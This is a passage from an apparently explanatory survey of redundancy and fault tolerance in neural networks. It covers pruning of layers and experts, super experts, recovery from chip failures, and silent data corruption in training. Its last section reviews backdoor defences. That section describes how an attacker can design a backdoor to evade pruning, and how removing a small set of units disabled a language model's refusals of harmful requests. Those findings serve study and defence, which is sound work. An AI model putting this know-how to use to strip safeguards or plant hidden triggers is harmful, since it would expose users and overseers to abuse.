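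*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that two tests of redundancy can give different results for the same layers. Replacement copies one layer's weights into another layer's place to check whether the first can perform the second's function. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run and only their order changes. Garcia measures the damage in both tests as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

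On one version of GPT-2, the two tests largely agreed. Replacement changed the output little for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, with a divergence below 0.10, but the divergence was 2.60 for the first two layers. On Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B, the tests disagreed about which layers to remove, and removing those chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage. On Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model of similar size, both tests led to about equally good choices.

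A third method, which looks for layers with similar internal activity, did worse than interchange on Qwen3-8B. It picked layer 7, whose removal raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent, while interchange picked layer 17, whose removal raised it by 2.5 per cent. When Garcia removed three layers, perplexity rose by 24.3 per cent with the third method and 10.2 per cent with interchange. No single measure of similarity can therefore show that a layer is redundant in every model. Garcia judged the removals by perplexity, which can stay low in a model that no longer solves problems.

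### Whether reasoning survives

Predicting the next token of an existing text is an easier test than writing a long answer, because the model always receives the correct preceding text. When it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing an error that ruins the answer. About 82 per cent of answers would avoid such an error. If damage to the model raised the chance to 1 per cent, only about 13 per cent would, yet a test of single predictions would barely show the change.

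*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found this kind of fragility in newer models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Removing a single layer could sharply lower scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval+). Scores on classification tests were much more robust. The critical layers differed between families and between tasks, so the layers that are critical in one model may not be critical in another.

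*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) lists layers 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-8B among the critical ones. In the worst cases, removing one layer lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Showing the model four worked examples instead of one raised its overall score but did not prevent these drops.

*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examined the errors models make after some of their layers are removed. In one example, a model found the right candidate solution early on, then kept rechecking the same invalid alternatives and made no further progress. Models that reason in writing normally do better when they can write for longer, but those with missing layers often fell into such loops, and the extra length stopped helping.

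A damaged model may still pick out a correct answer that it can no longer produce. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested a pruned model on questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. The pruned model often failed to write the answer but still chose it from a list. Both formats used the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the gap.

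In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap can be in mixture-of-experts models. They removed a quarter of the experts from three models and replaced each with its average output. The table gives the share of the intact model's score that remained.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 92% | 5% | 0% |
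| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 97% | 65% | 17% |
| Moonlight | 96% | 44% | 0% |

Guessing inflates the figures in the multiple-choice column only slightly. The models still kept 79, 93 and 91 per cent of their margin above chance. All 500 programs that the pruned Moonlight wrote contained syntax errors, so unfair marking did not cause the collapse in programming.

How much mathematical ability a network loses also depends on how the engineer picks the experts to remove. Ali and colleagues had chosen them by their activity on general text. When they used school mathematics problems instead and redirected tokens to the remaining experts, OLMoE scored 44.3 per cent on GSM8K with half its experts removed, against 45.5 per cent intact. But no model with half its experts removed solved any problem in HumanEval, another programming test. How much loss a network can bear therefore depends on the task.

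### Super weights and super experts

In a few models, removing a tiny part of the network does more harm than removing half the experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Yu and colleagues (2024), who drew attention to super weights, a few unusually large weights that are crucial to a whole model's performance.

A single weight can matter so much because each entry in a feedforward network's output is a sum of thousands of products. The network computes a long list of intermediate values, then multiplies them by a final matrix of weights. Usually no single product dominates the sum. But if an intermediate value of 400 is multiplied by a weight of 2, the product adds 800 to the sum, and removing the weight removes nearly the whole entry.

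In a mixture-of-experts model, such extreme outputs arise in the super experts. Su and colleagues found three of these among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. The router gives super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of the text, whatever it is, and outlier weights in the experts' final matrices turn that token into an output with a few enormous entries.

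These entries build up in the residual stream over the three layers and persist through nearly all the later ones. Researchers call them massive activations, and they can be up to 100,000 times larger than other values in the stream. When Su and colleagues removed all three super experts, the massive activations disappeared.

Massive activations affect the attention heads. In each head, a token's attention to itself and the tokens before it adds up to one. Many heads direct most of it to the token with the massive activations, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink need not carry useful meaning, but it keeps most of the head's attention away from the other tokens. Without the super experts, attention to the sink fell by about 90 per cent or more across the layers, which affects every token that follows. If a head had given 0.8 of its attention to the sink, a 90 per cent fall would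 leave 0.08 there and raise the total for all other tokens from 0.2 to 0.92.

The damaged model then repeated itself until it reached the length limit on nearly every problem in a mathematics test. Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of the sinks. Their removal experiments show that the super experts produce the massive activations. It is less certain that losing the sinks caused the loss of reasoning, because removing an expert also removes anything else it was doing.

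Su and colleagues identify super experts by recording the largest output value of every expert. A super expert's value must be in the top 0.5 per cent and exceed a tenth of the largest value in the model, and the expert must lie in a layer where massive activations form. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three highest values were 744, 540 and 430. The fourth was 63.5, just below the cut-off of 74.4, so the cut-off is partly a convention, though the gap between the third and fourth values is wide.

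They compared the removal of super experts with the removal of equally many experts chosen at random:

| Model and tests | Super experts removed | Average score, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Perplexity, before and after losing super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mostly multiple choice | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, long reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
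| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 3.33 → 5.18 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, mostly multiple choice | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 3.84 → 6.23 |

Both rows for Qwen3-30B-A3B show the effect of removing the same three super experts. On mostly multiple-choice questions, the model seems to keep more than three quarters of its ability, but it keeps almost none when it has to reason at length. Its GSM8K result falls in between, dropping from 89.61 to 42.38, while removing three random experts left the score at 89.84. Random removal would rarely have revealed the problem, since three experts picked at random from 6,144 have about a 1 in 680 chance of including a super expert.

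A model's abilities can collapse while its perplexity stays low, as happened with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Damage raised its perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, which means that the probability it gave the correct next token, taken as a geometric mean over a text, fell from about 0.30 to about 0.19. Its perplexity was still lower than the 8.70 of the intact Qwen3-30B-A3B, although this comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently. Yet the damaged DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems from two years of a mathematics competition, while the intact Qwen model solved over 70 per cent in each year.

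### Which models have super experts

Su and colleagues found super experts in every model they examined, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and reported that training after the initial phase did not change which experts they were. Ali and colleagues applied the same procedure to three models. They found the same two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but none in Moonlight, because its activations grew smoothly from layer to layer. OLMoE had none by the original definition. A test adjusted for OLMoE's much smaller activations identified one expert, but removing that expert had no measurable effect.

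Moonlight and DeepSeek-V2-Lite both have 64 experts in each layer from which the router picks six, plus two that process every token. The number and layout of experts therefore cannot explain why only one of the models has super experts. Their routers turn scores into weights differently, and the models were trained differently, but Ali and colleagues did not test which difference is responsible.

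In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, removing the two super experts lowered the average score on nine multiple-choice tests by 8.9 points compared with removing two other experts from the same layers. A good pruning method could remove 832 experts, half the total, and lower the average by only 6.0 points. Removing just the more important super expert lowered the average by 5.2 points but raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76.

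The number of tokens an expert handles is a poor guide to its importance. When Ali and colleagues pruned the half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts that the router used least, they removed the more important super expert. Restoring it closed over 80 per cent of the gap to a better pruning method. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) also found that models adapted to a task by a specially trained prompt could depend on experts they rarely used. So Li and colleagues' test on DeepSeek V3, in which losing the most-used experts hardly mattered at first, may not have covered the worst case.

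Extreme outputs are not a reliable guide to which parts matter either. Ali and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which half of OLMoE's experts to remove. The choices differed in only about 30 experts, but the model scored about 29 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, after one and 25 or 26 after the other. Guessing gives 25. The experts responsible for the difference had outputs of ordinary size. The effect is small because the model had already lost most of its knowledge, but it shows that a model without super experts can still have parts that matter far more than others for a particular ability.

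Before removing anything, an engineer can record the largest output of every expert on a sample of texts and protect any super experts this reveals. Other critical parts are harder to find, and good average performance after random deletions gives little assurance that a particular deletion is safe. The engineer has to delete the specific parts due for removal and test the model on the tasks it will perform, having it write out full answers. If a chip failure disables a part, there is no time to test, so the operator needs the results in advance.

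## Finding and isolating faulty hardware

Operators of large models have to expect chip failures. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of one failure every 7.9 hours on a cluster of 1,024 chips. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* uses a measured uptime of 99.5 per cent per machine. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 40 such machines is down at any moment is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent. Chips that stop are fairly easy to find and work around, but a chip that keeps running and returns wrong numbers is much harder to find, and during training its errors can reach every copy of the model.

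### When a chip stops

Heartbeats are regular signals that show a process is still running. If none arrives within a set timeout, a monitoring program treats the process as dead. A long timeout delays recovery, while a short one may disconnect a healthy chip that is only slow.

ReviveMoE, Li and colleagues' recovery system, pauses the whole service when a heartbeat signal is missing or the hardware raises a serious alarm. It then has to recover the answers that the failed chip was generating. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to decide how much weight to give each one, then adds up their values using those weights. Chips store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

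When a chip fails, its stored keys and values are lost, but the text of each unfinished answer remains in the host computer's memory. ReviveMoE sends the user's prompt and the partial answer to a healthy chip as one longer prompt. That chip recomputes the keys and values for all these tokens together, which is much faster than generating the answer again token by token. Meanwhile, the other chips stop processing their current token and use a log to undo the memory changes they made for it.

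ReviveMoE must then handle the lost weights. Every attention chip holds a full set of attention weights, so losing a chip reduces only the system's capacity. Experts don't always have spare copies. If they do, ReviveMoE deletes the lost copies from its address list. Otherwise, it either runs without the lost experts or converts an attention chip and loads them onto it.

Finally, the remaining chips have to rebuild their communication. The system renumbers them to close the gap and loads a compiled program for the smaller group. Compiling that program from scratch took 12.9 minutes, so Li and colleagues prepare programs for common failures in advance, which cuts this step to 6 to 8 seconds.

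Recovery takes the 10.2 seconds mentioned earlier only if the system doesn't have to load weights from disk. When an attention chip had to be converted, recovery took about 53 seconds, including 40.6 seconds to load the weights, but this was still faster than a restart. Li and colleagues suggest combining the options, so that the service runs without the lost experts while another chip loads them in the background.

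### Running without the lost experts

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much answer quality drops in the meantime. DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. If the operator spreads them over 32 chips, losing one chip removes eight experts per layer, or 1/32 of the total. The table gives Li and colleagues' full results for removing the experts that each test used most and for removing evenly spaced ones.

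| Share of experts lost | Average of ten scores, most-used lost | Average, evenly spaced lost | GSM8K, most-used lost | GSM8K, evenly spaced lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 1/32 | 0.681 | 0.679 | 0.650 | 0.635 |
| 1/16 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.637 |
| 1/8 | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.534 |
| 1/2 | 0.542 | 0.631 | 0.111 | 0.523 |

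When 1/32 of the experts are lost, the changes in score are too small and inconsistent to mean much. The mathematics score even rose slightly when the most-used experts were missing. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that a service spread over 32 or more expert chips can lose one with little harm, at least on these tests. With fewer chips, each failure removes a larger share of the experts.

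Li and colleagues present removing the most-used experts as a worst case, but their method makes the test milder than that. They added up each expert number's use across all layers, then disabled the most-used numbers in every layer. Expert 7 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 7 in another, so they disabled some experts that their own layer seldom used and kept some that it used heavily.

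These losses are mild compared with the collapse of DeepSeek-R1 when Su and colleagues removed its ten super experts. Su and colleagues chose individual experts with extreme outputs and tested long reasoning, while Li and colleagues disabled whole sets of experts by number and used mainly multiple-choice tests. Li and colleagues do not report whether their sets contained any super experts, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of removal on the same model and tests.

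The safest response for an operator is to keep spare copies of super experts. Copying only the most-used experts may leave some super experts out, because the router may rarely select them, as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Keeping copies ready

Tarragon, a system built at the University of California, Riverside, and elsewhere, avoids pausing the whole service when one chip fails. It puts attention and experts on separate chips and treats the tokens passing between them as heartbeats, or signs that a chip is still working. If tokens stop arriving, the waiting chip sends a probe. If it gets no reply, it sends the same data to another chip that holds the same expert. An expert keeps no record of earlier tokens, so a copy with the same weights can repeat the lost calculation.

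Tarragon keeps these copies, called shadow experts, idle in spare chip memory until a failure, because running several experts on one chip at once can slow them all down. The main drawback is the memory they use, which the Tarragon paper estimates at about 2.5 gigabytes for each DeepSeek-R1 expert.

Losing an attention chip is more expensive because its stored keys and values disappear. Without a backup, the stall is roughly

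T = T_w + L · t_p + [(i − 1) · L + ℓ] · t_d,

where T_w is the time needed to restart the chip's process, L is the number of layers, t_p and t_d are the times that a layer takes to process the prompt and to generate one token, and the failure occurs in layer ℓ of token i. In a comparable system without Tarragon's protection, a restart took 18.5 seconds, and each of 32 layers took 0.85 milliseconds per generated token. A failure at the end of token 1,000 would therefore cost about 46 seconds, 27 of them spent regenerating text that the user had already seen.

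To avoid this, Tarragon copies new keys and values to a separate machine whenever the network is idle. The copying reduced speed only from 1,148 to 1,147 tokens per second, while pausing to save everything after every eight tokens cut it by more than half. When the designers killed one process, the stall lasted 0.3 seconds for an expert chip and 0.4 seconds for an attention chip, compared with about 64 seconds in the unprotected system.

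Sun and colleagues also require every expert to be restored, but they accept a short pause. During each exchange of data, each chip in their system waits for a signal from every other chip. If a signal doesn't arrive within one second, the chip marks the sender as inactive and continues without it. The system then restores the lost experts from copies on other chips or, if no copies survive, from a backup of the model in the machines' ordinary memory. This backup uses about 167.5 gigabytes on each of four machines. Users lose any answers in progress at the time of the failure and have to resend their requests.

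Recovery from a single failure took 11 seconds, and a second pause of 8 seconds let the repaired chip rejoin. A full restart took 348 seconds. The recovery pause stayed between roughly 6 and 11 seconds even when 16 chips failed together, a case Li and colleagues' system does not cover.

These times don't show which system is best, because Tarragon was tested running Mixtral-8x7B on 16 chips, a much smaller job than running DeepSeek V3, and Li and colleagues' restart time leaves out some preparation that a real restart might need. All three systems also assume that a faulty chip stops or becomes unreachable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system would miss a chip that only slows down. All three would miss silent data corruption, because a chip that miscalculates still sends heartbeats and answers probes on time.

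### Faulty machines in training

Silent corruption has many causes, including manufacturing defects, ageing and radiation. Error-correcting codes repair most bits that change in memory, but they don't cover mistakes made during a calculation. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

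The redundancy used in training can spread hardware errors. Many machines hold identical copies of the model, and each computes a gradient from different text. The gradient specifies how every weight should change to improve the predictions. The machines average their gradients, and every copy makes the same update. If one machine's gradient is wrong, the error enters the average and reaches all the copies. The copies remain identical, so comparing their weights afterwards doesn't reveal the error.

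Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied this problem on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. The provider tests each machine on installation and again whenever a customer returns it. The tests put the chips and connections under heavy load and include a short training run with known correct results. Some of the 15 machines had passed the initial tests and become faulty later, and a long training job can keep a machine busy for months without another test.

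Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so they used a compiler that fixes the order. Healthy machines then produced identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine had to be corruption. To measure errors separately in each module, the researchers copied the correct results over the wrong ones before the next module began. In another experiment, they corrected the weights only at the end of each training step, and in a third they let the errors accumulate.

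Error rates varied widely between machines. On the worst machine, 2.9 per cent of the attention modules' output values were wrong, while three machines made no errors in this first experiment. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were more than a hundred times too large or too small. The effect on the gradient was still modest, and even on the worst machine the error never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the correct gradient's size.

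When Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over 2,500 steps, the training loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, was nearly identical on all the machines. But the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones. On one faulty machine, they matched exactly until step 450 and then diverged quickly. The drift was about equally fast on most faulty machines, regardless of how many errors they made. This suggests that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that ordinary training dynamics then widen the gap.

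Faulty hardware can change the course of training without necessarily making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from those of the healthy machine's model no more than if the training examples had come in a different random order. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading test called CosmosQA, and the finished model answered no questions correctly. The healthy machine's model scored 90.8 per cent, and the model had scored 56.3 per cent before fine-tuning. On two other machines, similar jumps came earlier and training recovered.

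The study probably understates how often errors occur in normal use, because correcting every module's output slows the chips down and some faults appear only under heavy load. One machine made very few errors when every module's output was corrected, but produced a wrong gradient at every step when Ma and colleagues made corrections less often.

### Checksums and repeated calculations

One way to detect a wrong result is to calculate part of it by a second method that takes less computation. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a chip multiplies a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. A checksum gets the same totals without using the product. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these totals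 gives 1 · 11 + 2 · 15 = 41 and 3 · 11 + 4 · 15 = 93. If the chip had written 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail.

Checking a large matrix multiplication with checksums takes far less work than repeating it. But rounding causes small mismatches even on healthy chips, so the check has to tolerate them and can miss small errors. When Ma and colleagues added checksums to their training runs, the checks often flagged errors on only one of the faulty machines. Their method also required 32-bit numbers, whereas the main experiments used a 16-bit format.

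In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) suspect that the real faults were outside the parts of the chip that multiply matrices. If so, checksums on the multiplications could not have caught them, no matter how tight the tolerance was.

Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation may be the most reliable check. They propose adding one extra machine, a shadow, to a training job. At each step, the shadow repeats the work of one other machine, and the system compares their gradients before averaging. In a job with 100 machines, this would add about 1 per cent to the hardware. If the shadow checked each machine in turn, it would take at most 100 steps to find one that errs at every step, but it would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching an error that lasts a single step. A mismatch also doesn't show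 which of the two machines is wrong, so a third has to repeat the calculation to break the tie, as in von Neumann's majority vote.

### Watching for odd updates

Altenbernd and colleagues looked for a check that takes less compute and reacts only to harmful errors. They trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single healthy chip and flipped bits in the inputs to its matrix multiplications. This let them control where and when each fault occurred, which isn't possible on real faulty machines, but they had to assume what a fault looks like.

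The 16-bit format stores each number as a sign, eight exponent bits that set its scale and seven bits for the remaining digits, and only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults were far more harmful in the backward pass, where the network computes gradients, than in the forward pass, where it makes predictions. Frequent faults also did more damage than rare ones. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in every thousandth step, 4.77 with one in about every tenth step and 7.38 with one in every step.

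Training programs usually limit the damage from a huge gradient with gradient clipping. If the gradient's overall size G exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies the whole gradient by τ/G. Clipping usually helped, but if a fault makes G infinite, τ/G is zero and the program discards the entire gradient. In a job with thousands of machines, one such fault could waste all their work for that step, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

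Their detector measures the typical size of the weight changes in each part of the network and keeps the largest of these values, R. It raises an alarm if R changes between two steps by more than

μ / (α · √ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, α sets the sensitivity and ΔG is the increase in the gradient's size since the last step. With α = 0.05 and an increase of 4, the threshold is ten times the average change. With an increase of only 0.01, it is 200 times the average. A sudden change in the weights therefore triggers an alarm more easily if the gradient has also jumped. A gradient of infinite or undefined size always does.

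After an alarm, the program repeats the last training step. In tests lasting 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps, the largest model's loss rose from 3.26 to 3.34 without the detector but stayed at 3.26 with it. The two smaller models also recovered fully with the detector. The detector slowed training by about 1 per cent. Without it, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

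These results are encouraging, but Altenbernd and colleagues switched the fault off while the program repeated the step, and a lasting defect could corrupt the repeated step too. The detector also does not flag errors that leave the size of the update roughly normal. Altenbernd and colleagues regard these errors as mostly harmless noise.

### Errors that last without showing

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a kind of error that gives little warning but has lasting effects. They trained two models with about 130 million parameters and corrupted 100,000 output values of one module in 1 per cent of the steps. They compared the largest rise in the loss during training with the rise that remained at the end.

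Errors in attention values or in the outputs of feedforward networks caused the largest immediate jumps in loss, but these mostly faded. Errors in queries and keys hardly raised the loss at first, yet left the largest rise at the end. A wrong query or key changes which tokens a head attends to, but the head's attention weights still sum to one, so its output can be normal in size while carrying information from the wrong tokens.

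Xia and colleagues corrupted many more values at a time than Altenbernd and colleagues, who had found the forward pass fairly robust, and they used a stricter standard. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Xia and colleagues compared each remaining rise in the loss with the differences between fault-free runs, which were below 0.0005 at the end of training. A rise larger than that can still be too small for a user to notice.

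The protection system TrainSDC calculates all queries and keys twice. To save memory, it reduces each set of results to a 128-bit fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. To detect other errors in the forward pass, it measures how much each module changes the size of the residual stream. All the machines in the job hold the same weights, so these changes should be similar. If one machine's change differs too much from the median of the others, the system repeats the step.

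In the backward pass, TrainSDC makes errors less harmful without trying to detect them. Flipping exponent bit j, counted from zero, multiplies a number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by that factor if the bit was 1. For j = 4, the factor is 65,536. Small gradients have many zeros in the relevant exponent bits, so a flip can make one huge. TrainSDC multiplies the gradients by a suitable power of two during the calculation, which turns more of these bits into ones. A flip is then more likely to shrink a gradient to almost nothing, which does little harm because only one contribution is lost.

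On two models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, the system kept training close to normal when faults were rare, and it still worked when they were frequent enough to make unprotected training fail. It slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. Like the detector for odd updates, it relies on faults being temporary. If a damaged chip makes the same mistake in both copies of a calculation, the fingerprints match, and only a calculation on a different chip can expose this common-mode fault.

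### Taking a machine out of a training job

After detecting corruption, an operator has to find the machine that caused it. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that their detector could run separately on each machine, before the gradients are averaged, to identify the source. But if each of 10,000 machines raised a false alarm once every 100,000 steps, the job would have to repeat nearly a tenth of its steps. Running the detector on the averaged gradient avoids this accumulation of false alarms but doesn't identify which machine to remove.

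The comparison with the median in TrainSDC points to a particular machine, as long as the others are healthy. Xia and colleagues also mention AEGIS, a system designed to detect silent corruption during training and identify the faulty chip. When a machine fails the tests, the cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study takes it out of service, repairs it and later returns it to use.

Operators usually repair the model by going back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from earlier in training, and continuing from there on healthy machines. This works only if the checkpoint is older than the first harmful error. Otherwise the saved weights already contain the damage, and replacing the machine won't remove it. One of Ma and colleagues' machines persistently corrupted its calculations while its training loss stayed identical to the healthy machine's, so an operator watching the loss would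 not have known how far back to go.

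## Finding a fault the network has learned

To find a learned fault, an engineer has to compare inputs that bring it out with inputs that don't, and look for an internal measurement that differs between them. Without examples of the fault, the engineer has to look for some other property that faulty parts tend to share. Checksums and repeated calculations can catch a faulty chip because a healthy chip would give a different result, but they can't detect a learned fault because every healthy chip reproduces it.

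Researchers often test search methods on backdoors they plant themselves, so they know both the trigger and the output it should cause. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, and clean accuracy, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the network handles correctly. Removing the right parts lowers the attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

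### Units that are silent on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, planted backdoors in networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. For the face network, they added a particular pair of sunglasses to photographs of 180 people and labelled every altered photograph as one target person. The trained network then identified everyone who wore these sunglasses as the target, but it still recognised 97.8 per cent of ordinary faces.

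Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor's trigger activates units that are dormant on clean inputs, as if the backdoor used the network's spare capacity. Liu and colleagues later turned this into a search method. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each unit's average output, and removes units one by one, starting with the lowest average. The first removals change nothing, because these units respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next removals disable the backdoor. The defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs starts to fall.

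Liu and colleagues applied this method to one late layer of each network and stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by 4 per cent. Attack success fell from 99 per cent to 0 for faces, from 77 to 13 for speech and from 98 to 35 for traffic signs. The backdoors kept working until 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units had been removed.

An attacker who expects this defence can evade it by pruning the quiet units first, training the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restoring the quiet units as decoys. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the face network, the backdoor kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy to below 23 per cent.

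Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean examples, changes only the units that clean inputs activate, so it can leave a dormant backdoor untouched. Fine-pruning first prunes the dormant backdoor units, then uses fine-tuning to alter any backdoor that shares units that also process clean inputs. The table shows the results in per cent, with "evasive" marking the attacks designed to survive pruning.

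| Network and attack | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 → 97.8 |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 → 98.8 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9 → 87.3 |
| Faces, evasive | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Speech, evasive | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 → 98.6 |
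| Traffic signs, evasive | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 82.0 → 87.4 |

A backdoor can also end up in working units without any such effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks on spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The poisoned training examples had correct labels, so the network learned the trigger with the same units it used for clean examples. Pruning the least active units left attack success unchanged in three of the tested cases and lowered it by at most 28 percentage points in the others.

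### Units that are sensitive to small changes

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a way to detect a backdoor without the trigger. They multiplied each unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, a constant added to the unit's sum, by 1 + ξ. An algorithm chose the values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that caused the most errors on images without the trigger. Backdoored networks made more errors than a healthy one under the same limit, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's target.

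A dormant unit may be just below the point where it starts to respond. Suppose a rectified linear unit's weighted inputs add up to 4.9 on a clean image and its bias is −5. The total is −0.1, so the unit outputs zero. Raising the weights by 4 per cent changes the total to about 0.1, and the unit becomes active. If it belongs to a backdoor, it now pushes the network towards the attacker's answer.

To decide which units to remove, Wu and Wang give each one a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. They then adjust the masks to minimise

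α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ, 1 + ξ),

where L is the error on clean images and the maximum is over all permitted values of δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second makes it resistant to small changes. Units whose masks end up below a threshold are removed. The first term also matters for safety, since a part that the whole network relies on may be just as sensitive as a backdoor.

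Given 500 clean images, Wu and Wang's method lowered average attack success across six kinds of attack on an image classifier from 97.6 to 1.2 per cent. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0 to 92.5 per cent. Fine-pruning left average attack success at 21.3 per cent and clean accuracy at 92.0 per cent. The two methods differed most on an attack that blends the trigger into the whole image, which succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time after fine-pruning and 0.5 per cent after Wu and Wang's method. Recent work still compares new methods with both, for example *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text.

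### Tracing an output back to units

Attribution divides responsibility for an output among the units that helped produce it. The simplest method multiplies a unit's activity by the slope of the output, which is how much the output changes per small change in that activity. This estimates the effect of removing the unit, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose an unwanted output equals a unit's activity up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. If the activity is 3, the slope is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though removing the unit would lower the output from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method instead averages the slope over activities from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activity of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

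In *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels in the training data, a fault that involves no attacker. They used integrated gradients to compute how much each part of an input contributed to the network's answer, and used the resulting patterns to separate probably mislabelled examples from good ones. They then used a regression on the units' activity to identify those most sensitive to the bad examples. Removing these units and fine-tuning on the good examples gained about 10 percentage points over standard retraining on a set of small photographs. This gain comes from the whole procedure, so it does not show how accurately the regression picked out the units.

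Scoring units one at a time can miss a group that produces the fault together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives every unit in a language model an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to set all the switches together. It looks for a clean subnetwork that answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and a backdoor subnetwork that produces the attacker's output. Penalties keep the backdoor subnetwork small and limit its overlap with the clean one.

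The identified backdoor subnetwork made up 0.42 per cent of the units. Ablating it lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 0.4 per cent and kept over 99 per cent of the model's general performance. But the method accepts any small set whose removal stops the attack, so other sets might work equally well. It also needs triggered prompts and the attacker's output. Yu and colleagues used the same approach to find the parts that make a model refuse harmful requests. Removing 3.03 per cent of the attention heads and 0.79 per cent of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8 to 96.9 per cent.

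Defenders who don't know the trigger have to use less specific signals. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways of removing the least informative attention heads while monitoring accuracy. A gradient-based method worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure. Two others, one based on reinforcement learning and one on statistical uncertainty, did better when the trigger was a writing style. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger therefore can't tell which method to choose.

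### Comparing activity with and without the fault

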